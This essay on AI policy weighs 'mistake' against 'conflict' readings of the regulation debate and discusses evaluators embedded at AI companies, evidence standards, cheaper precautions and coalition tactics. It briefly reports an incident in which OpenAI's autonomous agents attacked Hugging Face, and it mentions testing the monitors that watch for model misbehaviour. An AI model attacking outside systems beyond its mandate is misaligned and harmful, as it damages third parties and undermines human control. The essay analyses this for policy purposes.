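Some experts have changed their minds, but mostly because AI improved, not because of studies meant to persuade them. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he no longer expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to overtake people. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also shortened his forecasts after ChatGPT came out. The experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved closer together as AI advanced, whereas the warnings Field showed survey respondents had no clear effect.

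Real incidents may persuade people better than laboratory demonstrations. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that this and similar incidents, along with faster progress, convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that the danger was urgent enough to justify slowing development. But some of the most prominent, such as Amodei, had been warning about AI for years, so the incidents strengthened a worry they already had rather than winning over sceptics.

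Joint assessments are meant to establish what people on different sides can agree on. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain and which Bengio chairs. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It summarises research and recommends no policies. It reported that some experts consider loss of human control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

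No study seems to have measured whether the International AI Safety Report changed anyone's mind. A large effect on the public seems unlikely, since telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree barely changed their views on policy, and AI experts have no comparable agreement. Bengio, who chairs the report, has also campaigned for AI regulation, which gives sceptics a reason to check it for slant. The report is more likely to help by separating disputes about facts from disputes about what to do. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both contributed to it, although they have argued opposite sides on how much evidence regulation requires.

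### Getting at evidence that companies hold

If interests drive the dispute, the most useful evidence may be held by people with a reason to keep it private, or may not exist because nobody wanted to write it down. As an example of the second problem, Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell quote legal advice in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warning companies that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. A company that follows such advice will have little to give investigators. A legal duty to record dangers would remove the advantage of not recording them and let outsiders compare what a company knew with what it said.

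Employees can reveal what documents leave out, but they need legal protection. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. Many older whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that much of what worried them was legal. Legal researchers could work out which lawful but dangerous conduct employees should be protected for reporting, and who should receive the reports.

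Companies can also pay for research without choosing who does it. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received roughly half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from carmakers since 1980. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles to early deaths, and demanded its raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The institute gave the data to a separate team, which largely confirmed the findings in 2000. Industry kept arguing about pollution rules but could no longer say that only Harvard had seen the data. A similar body for AI would need access to models as well as funding.

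### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders used to test most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let assessors work inside their offices.

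Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its results. Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: the non-profit laboratory Transluce, Apollo Research, METR, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

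| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but it can require redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can request redactions of non-public information |
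| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

All three assessors may tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Neither METR nor Transluce accepted payment, though the companies covered computing costs. Transluce will also give an unredacted copy of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

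Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR can set its own priorities, but only within an agreed study of misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is sensible for a security flaw, but it could also delay bad news.

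Access to staff matters because employees know where to look. A safety researcher told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

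Anthropic's more generous terms still left the public with little to check. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its November report, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. People who fear a race would want that information withheld, but so would a company protecting its lead, so we can't tell from the explanation which motive mattered more.

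The veto has mattered less than what METR got to see. Anthropic still had the right to block publication of a lighter review in October, which METR based on a single internal report, but it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Once METR could see far more, Anthropic had more to hide, whether or not its reasons were good.

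Even limited access can reveal a difference between private and public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap is small, far smaller than the one in the tobacco documents, but the public would not have known about it without an outside reader.

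Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. The objection about authority is the most serious, because a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. Governments could fix this problem, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such assessors.

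Under any of these terms, a company could ask assessors to leave a damning memo out of their report if the memo was confidential. The tobacco companies' internal documents were confidential too, until lawsuits forced their release.

### How much evidence should policy wait for?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 colleagues asked for strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised that article's undisclosed industry ties.

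Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can be impossible to meet, because without regulation companies may never produce the evidence. They separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register models or report incidents. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner. They list 15 rules meant to produce information, including outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection, and found that in February 2025 the United States had only one of them fully in place, a government institute to study AI.

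Weak evidence can justify a cheap rule but not an expensive one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a loss of 100, and strict limits would prevent it at a cost of 10. The limits would avoid an average loss of only 5, so they aren't worth imposing. Now suppose a reporting rule costs 0.5 and, if the danger is real, has a 50% chance of revealing it in time to impose the limits. The rule then has a 2.5% chance of saving 90 (the loss of 100 minus the 10 for the limits), an average benefit of 2.25, which exceeds its cost. The rule isn't worth adopting if the warning would come too late, as Yampolskiy would expect, or if the rule costs more than 2.25.

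*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) adds that waiting is riskier when companies do much of the safety research and choose what to publish. Even honest laboratory tests simplify the world, so a model can pass them and still behave unexpectedly after release. Hiscott wants institutes independent of the industry to study the risks, and compares reporting rules to nutrition labels, which burden food companies much less than a ban on an ingredient. OpenAI has disclosed more failures since Hiscott wrote, but METR's redacted report shows that companies still decide which evidence others can check.

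The comparison with tobacco is less convincing when critics use it to judge motives. Casper and colleagues compare a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 with 1965 congressional testimony in which a cancer doctor opposed action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The passages sound alike, but an honest person who thinks the evidence is thin would use the same words.

Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution from fossil fuels killed about 1,100 people a year. Strict limits on AI could similarly delay useful medicines or safety tools. Reporting rules are less burdensome, but Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the risk of needless paperwork "practically negligible", because complying with fifteen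 such rules could cost a small company a large share of its revenue.

The two camps have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. It supports measures such as more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. The remaining dispute is mostly about when to impose strict limits. The International AI Safety Report calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early measures may prove unnecessary while late ones may leave people unprotected.

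### Making precautions cheaper

In the threshold example from the beginning, a developer and a bystander agreed that the chance of harm was 5% but disagreed about a delay that would prevent it. The table shows how different kinds of research or law would affect the developer. The bystander, whose threshold is 1%, favours the delay in every case.

| Change | Chance of harm | Developer's cost | Developer's loss from the harm | Developer's threshold | Developer's position |
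| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 20 | 100 | 20% | Opposes |
| A study doubles the estimate | 10% | 20 | 100 | 20% | Opposes |
| Engineers find a cheaper way to get the same safety | 5% | 4 | 100 | 4% | Favours |
| Courts would make the developer pay 400 in damages | 5% | 20 | 500 | 4% | Favours |

The study would not help settle the dispute, but the cheaper precaution would end it without changing anyone's beliefs. So research on cheaper precautions can matter even when nobody is mistaken.

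DuPont's record on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits this fairly well. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it resumed the work and endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, so evidence mattered too, but DuPont could change its position more easily once it had something else to sell. This history also suggests that companies may not look for cheaper precautions unless they expect to need them.

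AI developers have already made some precautions cheaper. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers described filters that block attempts to get dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, from a model. The filters raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%, but a redesign published in January 2026 cut the increase to about 1%. Any company worried about the expense would now be less resistant to a rule requiring such filters.

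Cheaper precautions settle the dispute only if they are effective enough. If the version that costs 4 removes only half of the danger, the developer's threshold rises to 8%, and at 5% the dispute returns. Lower costs also help less when people oppose a policy for other reasons, as with the Republican voters who turned against solar farms while solar power was getting cheaper.

Liability can have the same effect as a lower cost, as the last row shows, but nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Researchers would need to work out how a court could estimate that risk, given the disagreement over probabilities.

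### Work that helps under both readings

Independent tests of cheap precautions are useful whether people are mistaken or protecting their interests. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to test the systems that monitor its models for bad behaviour, after an earlier exercise of the same kind. If sceptics and worried researchers don't know how well monitoring works, both will learn from the test. If OpenAI has a reason to overstate how well its monitoring works, an outside test will make that harder. And if the monitors do catch most misbehaviour, the company will have a precaution that costs much less than a pause.

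Publishing the evidence behind such tests helps for similar reasons. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks detailed public evidence is needed more now than audits of companies' claims, because most of those claims are too vague to verify. Rival companies could copy methods that work. Outside scientists could help decide how much safety is enough, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Readers could also tell which assessors were too friendly to the companies. Cotra wrote this in September, about six weeks before METR had to publish its conclusions about Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

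Building another artificial scenario in which a model misbehaves would probably achieve less under either reading. Sceptics already expect models to misbehave in such scenarios, and another demonstration doesn't make any precaution cheaper.

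## Which allies and tactics does each reading recommend?

If opponents are mistaken about a danger, it makes sense to show them the evidence and to work with employees who can raise concerns inside AI companies. If opponents are protecting their interests, the people who would be harmed, such as workers or parents, are better allies because they can put pressure on politicians and companies to act.

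The two approaches can interfere with each other. Company insiders may stop talking to a group that pickets their office, and the public may stop trusting a group that spends its time with executives.

### When opposing coalitions learn from each other

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate their work, and it often includes officials and researchers as well as campaigners. Sabatier assumed that people enter politics mainly to act on their beliefs, and he sorted those beliefs into three levels. The deep core is general values, such as how far to trust markets. The policy core covers how serious a problem is and who should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as which test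 a company should have to pass. People revise secondary beliefs fairly easily, policy core beliefs rarely, and deep core beliefs hardly ever.

Opposing coalitions are therefore most likely to learn from each other about details. Sabatier expected learning when both sides have enough technical skill to argue, accept the same measurements, and meet in a respected forum that enforces professional standards. The Lewis review of reactor safety met most of these conditions, and its members agreed on the earlier study's errors. The 2023 collaboration on AI risk had skilled participants and a forum, but no agreed way to measure the chance of extinction.

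These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier's *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework* compared the framework with six case studies. Koebele (2017) quotes an earlier judgement that studies of how learning emerges when opponents work together were still "in their infancy". More expert information doesn't guarantee learning, since people also use it against their opponents (Weible 2008).

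Sabatier thought major policy changes usually need an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster. When one comes, a coalition that has spent years agreeing on details with its opponents may have a workable bill ready, but it still needs enough supporters to pass it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can also support the same rule without sharing any beliefs. The economist Bruce Yandle named his theory of such alliances after the Baptists and bootleggers who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal sellers for the day. Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation needs both kinds of supporters. Moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and those who stand to profit help pay for the politics.

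The details of a rule show who profits. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined them. In 1977 the US Congress required costly pollution filters, called scrubbers, at all new coal power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of dirty eastern coal did too, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner western coal.

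A rule can still be good even if someone profits from it. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its quarterly profit rose by 81%. The rules protected the owls' habitat regardless of Weyerhaeuser's profits. The scrubber rule is easier to criticise, because it made some power plants pay for equipment when cleaner coal might have cut pollution more cheaply.

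A rule requiring AI developers to use one company's safety technique would have the same flaw. Requiring every developer's monitoring system to catch a certain share of misbehaviour would allow cheaper methods, including ones from new companies.

### How DuPont came to support the ozone treaty

DuPont is the best-known example of a company that became an ally. When two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont helped pay for research and asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results. But Johnson Wax, one of its customers, dropped CFCs from its aerosol cans in 1975, and other companies followed. US regulators then restricted most aerosol uses. European governments did not, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market.

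Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont later preferred a treaty. Ordinary CFCs had become barely profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the higher price, because replacing $2 of coolant in a $500 refrigerator with one costing seven times as much adds only $12. But refrigerator makers wouldn't pay extra while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals.

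Evidence also mattered. In 1986 two DuPont employees, one of them an atmospheric scientist, found that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested, and senior managers agreed to support a limit. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance one of "the green and the greedy", but they think science, politics and profit were all needed to produce the treaty.

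Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, gives profit a smaller role. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont had no proven substitutes in 1986 and endorsed only roughly a freeze on emissions. When negotiators moved towards a 50% cut, the industry "screamed bloody murder". The main technical advances came after governments signed the treaty in September 1987. Parson traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to executives at ICI, a British competitor, who had a reason to portray the treaty as an American trick.

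On either account, DuPont offered its support only after it had lost customers and strict US regulation looked likely. Campaigners who had relied on friendly talks in 1975 would probably have got the delay DuPont was asking for.

Earlier studies had concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% to 50% at any price, and campaigners could not dispute this alone because nobody outside the industry knew enough. The treaty dealt with this problem too. It set up independent panels of experts, including one on technology, to advise governments when they reviewed the limits, as Parson describes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

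DuPont remained a difficult ally. It lobbied to keep selling substitutes that also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, wanted help from US regulators to promote its newest coolants and hold off greener ones.

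### Why the US climate bill failed

American environmental groups tried a similar alliance on climate change. In 2007, several joined company leaders in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to promote a cap-and-trade law, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at local meetings. The Senate's leader gave up on the bill in July 2010 because no version had close to the 60 votes needed.

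In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) argued that USCAP had relied too much on bargaining among insiders. It expected companies to bring in Republican votes and relied on pollsters and advertisers to reach the public. But Republican politicians had more to fear from their own activists, who were organised in some 900 local groups, than from disappointed executives. In *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol added that many campaigners didn't understand how much small price rises matter to ordinary families. One had told a Harvard audience that a carbon price would "only" raise electricity bills by $25 a month. She proposed returning 75% to 80% of the revenue to citizens as annual cheques.

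Eric Pooley replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was the most effective part of the campaign and the main reason the bill passed the House. He thought the campaigners had also wanted public pressure, but had little time and organised it badly. Time argued that the bill could not have won 60 votes in 2009 even if it had sent everyone cheques. Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?* argues more generally that opponents can block a US bill at so many stages that defenders of the status quo usually win, so a narrow failure doesn't prove the tactics were wrong.

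Skocpol denied that the failure was narrow. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democrats had voted to prevent the Senate from passing climate legislation by a simple majority. Both sides had interests at stake, since Pooley worked for a USCAP member and, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), Skocpol wrote her report at the request of the Rockefeller Family Fund.

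Skocpol seems right that company support couldn't make up for weak public support, but her remedy is less certain to work. Canada returned most of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge to households, but the charge still became so unpopular that the government dropped it in 2025. In 2022 Congress passed a climate law based mainly on subsidies. Washington Monthly noted that both young climate activists and ExxonMobil's chief executive welcomed the deal that led to it. The law passed without Republican votes, and Republicans began to undo it three years later.

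Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would lack the ozone treaty's advantages. Replacing CFCs cost many buyers a little, whereas cutting emissions would cost a few industries a lot. AI policy seems to fall between the two. Many safety tests cost little, but a long pause would cost a handful of companies an enormous amount, so DuPont's example is a better guide to the politics of testing than of a pause.

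### Fight first, or find the best policy first?

Ngo suggests that campaigners first have to overrule the people who gain from the status quo, and that expert knowledge matters most once the obvious reforms are in place. Winning the vote for excluded groups took a political struggle, while choosing a good minimum wage takes evidence. He adds that people who see politics as conflict can still persuade bystanders. For example, he thinks Switzerland was wrong to stay out of the war against Nazi Germany, but that the Allies would have been foolish to treat it as an enemy.

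This order suits tobacco better than AI. Officials knew that higher cigarette taxes would save lives, so the remaining problem was to pass them. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether a national pause would reduce the danger or let less careful developers abroad take the lead, so they need some expert help before they know what to fight for. A reader of Ngo's essay also warned that movements seeking power learn to ignore inconvenient facts, and that the resulting errors become policy if the movement wins.

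*Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* shows how fighting over shares can shrink the total. In 2020 San Francisco voters tied the amount of new office space to the amount of new affordable housing. Supporters of affordable housing hoped to secure their share of future growth. But a commenter pointed out that fees from office construction helped pay for affordable housing, so blocking offices could also prevent that housing from being built.

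The opposite order is also risky. Suppose an AI company asks its critics to help with safety research now and discuss binding rules later. The research may benefit everyone, but the critics will have less to bargain with once they have helped the company look responsible. They could instead offer to test the company's models if it publishes the results and supports a particular bill.

### Critics of present harms and people worried about extinction

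The two main groups of AI critics often distrust each other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter cited the paper on language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter distracted from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers. But they agreed with some of its proposals, including ways to label AI-generated media.

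In Sabatier's terms, the two groups have different policy cores but share many secondary beliefs. That was enough for joint opposition in 2025, when Congress considered the ten-year ban on state AI laws. State attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians opposed the ban alongside AI safety groups. They wanted to protect different laws and didn't need to agree about extinction risk to help defeat it.

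Such an alliance is easier to hold together against a bill than in favour of one. Limits on open-weight models, for example, might reduce dangerous misuse but make outside researchers more dependent on the largest companies. A critic of corporate power could reasonably oppose the limits while an ally worried about bioweapons supported them.

### Joint statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had advised Democratic presidents. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one. We would expect this if executives are willing to acknowledge a danger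 but not to accept a ban on their main project, though some may also have thought a ban would be unsafe or unworkable.

Support from both parties is valuable because it makes worry about AI less likely to become a sign of party loyalty, as worry about climate change did. But the statement attracted such different people partly because it left open difficult details, such as who would decide whether scientists agreed and how to enforce a ban in other countries.

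An even stranger group signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

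Safety researchers and accelerationists can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation and still want opposite things from it. If Anthropic restored its promise to pause, many safety researchers would be pleased and most accelerationists presumably would not. Anthropic's rivals could also benefit from this criticism without being any safer themselves.

Whether the statement was a good tactic depends on why Anthropic is racing. If its leaders sincerely think a careful company should stay at the front, public condemnation may reduce the signers' influence with staff who share their fears. If commercial pressure is pushing the company to race, a threat to its reputation shortly before it sells shares may be more effective than another private conversation.

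### The midterm campaigns

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive AI regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, started a rival network to support candidates who favoured safeguards, and Anthropic became a major donor. This fits the pattern Yandle described, since Anthropic may believe in the safeguards but would also spend less than its competitors to comply with rules it already follows.

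The campaigns were mostly about harms voters could see. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly, the pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

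The result is encouraging for those who want to organise the people who would be harmed, but it is weak evidence that the tactic works. In Transformer's assessment, AI as an issue decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group that backed many winners may have done so only because it backed many Democrats. Voters who want cheaper electricity may also lose interest once a law moves data centres elsewhere, and moving them would do little to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

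### When companies agree to slow down

An alliance with several companies raises a legal problem. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers accused the companies of an illegal agreement, based on their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. Competitors who agree to produce less can raise prices, which hurts customers. An agreement to slow down could both protect the public and enrich the companies, as the rules for the spotted owl did.

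Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

US courts have long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Campaigners therefore take less legal risk by asking companies to support legislation than by helping them reach a private agreement. A law would also bind developers that refused to join such an agreement.

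### The cost of misjudging an opponent

*Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes the choice in terms of punishment. Punishing people who do harm on purpose can make them stop, but punishing accidental harm achieves nothing and can start a feud.

People seem prone to the second error. In *The Devil Shift* (1987), Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin found that participants in a land-use dispute at Lake Tahoe tended to see their opponents as more malicious and more powerful than others did. Someone who made this mistake about AI might dismiss the superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration as industry apologists. The accusation would be false, since they had no obvious stake in the answer, and it might lose their support for precautions they would otherwise accept.

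Treating opponents as confused when they are protecting their interests wastes time. British governments did this with tobacco companies before health officials excluded the industry from policymaking. A group that depends on a company for access may also soften its criticism without noticing, and the company can cite the relationship as proof that it takes the danger seriously.

The table gives invented figures for the progress a campaign might make in a year against different kinds of opponent. A negative figure means the opponent used the time to strengthen its position.

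| Tactic | Opponent is honestly mistaken | Opponent is protecting an interest | Average if both are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private talks with no deadline | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Public campaign against the opponent | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Talks with a deadline and a public commitment to test | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Setting a deadline slightly annoys an honest opponent and lets a self-interested one delay for a few months. With these figures, it is the best choice when the chance that the opponent is honest is between 25% and 80%. Outside that range, the campaign should act on its belief about whether the opponent is honest. By the time tobacco companies' internal documents became public, the chance that the companies were honest was far below 25%.

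### Tactics that work under either reading

For AI, the commitment could be support for a written bill, since a company that has called for rules in general will find it harder to explain why it opposes a specific one. If the company objects to a detail, campaigners can change it and ask again. An honest company should eventually run out of objections. If the company keeps raising new ones, the campaigners will have lost only a few months, and outsiders will have some evidence about its motives.

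Campaigners can build public support during the talks, as long as they tell the company they are doing so. DuPont's history suggests that companies are more willing to talk when regulation looks likely. Public supporters would also remain if the company walked away. USCAP lacked that support in 2010.

It also helps to write rules that governments can tighten later on the advice of independent experts, as they did with the ozone treaty. An ally like DuPont can then profit from the first version without deciding what the next one requires. If the danger proves smaller than campaigners feared, the same experts can recommend loosening the rules, which gives honest sceptics a reason to take part.

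Campaigners can criticise a company without first establishing its motives. They can quote a safety promise and say that the company dropped it. Employees who think the decision was an honest mistake can then agree with the criticism, and executives who made the decision for commercial reasons still have to answer it.
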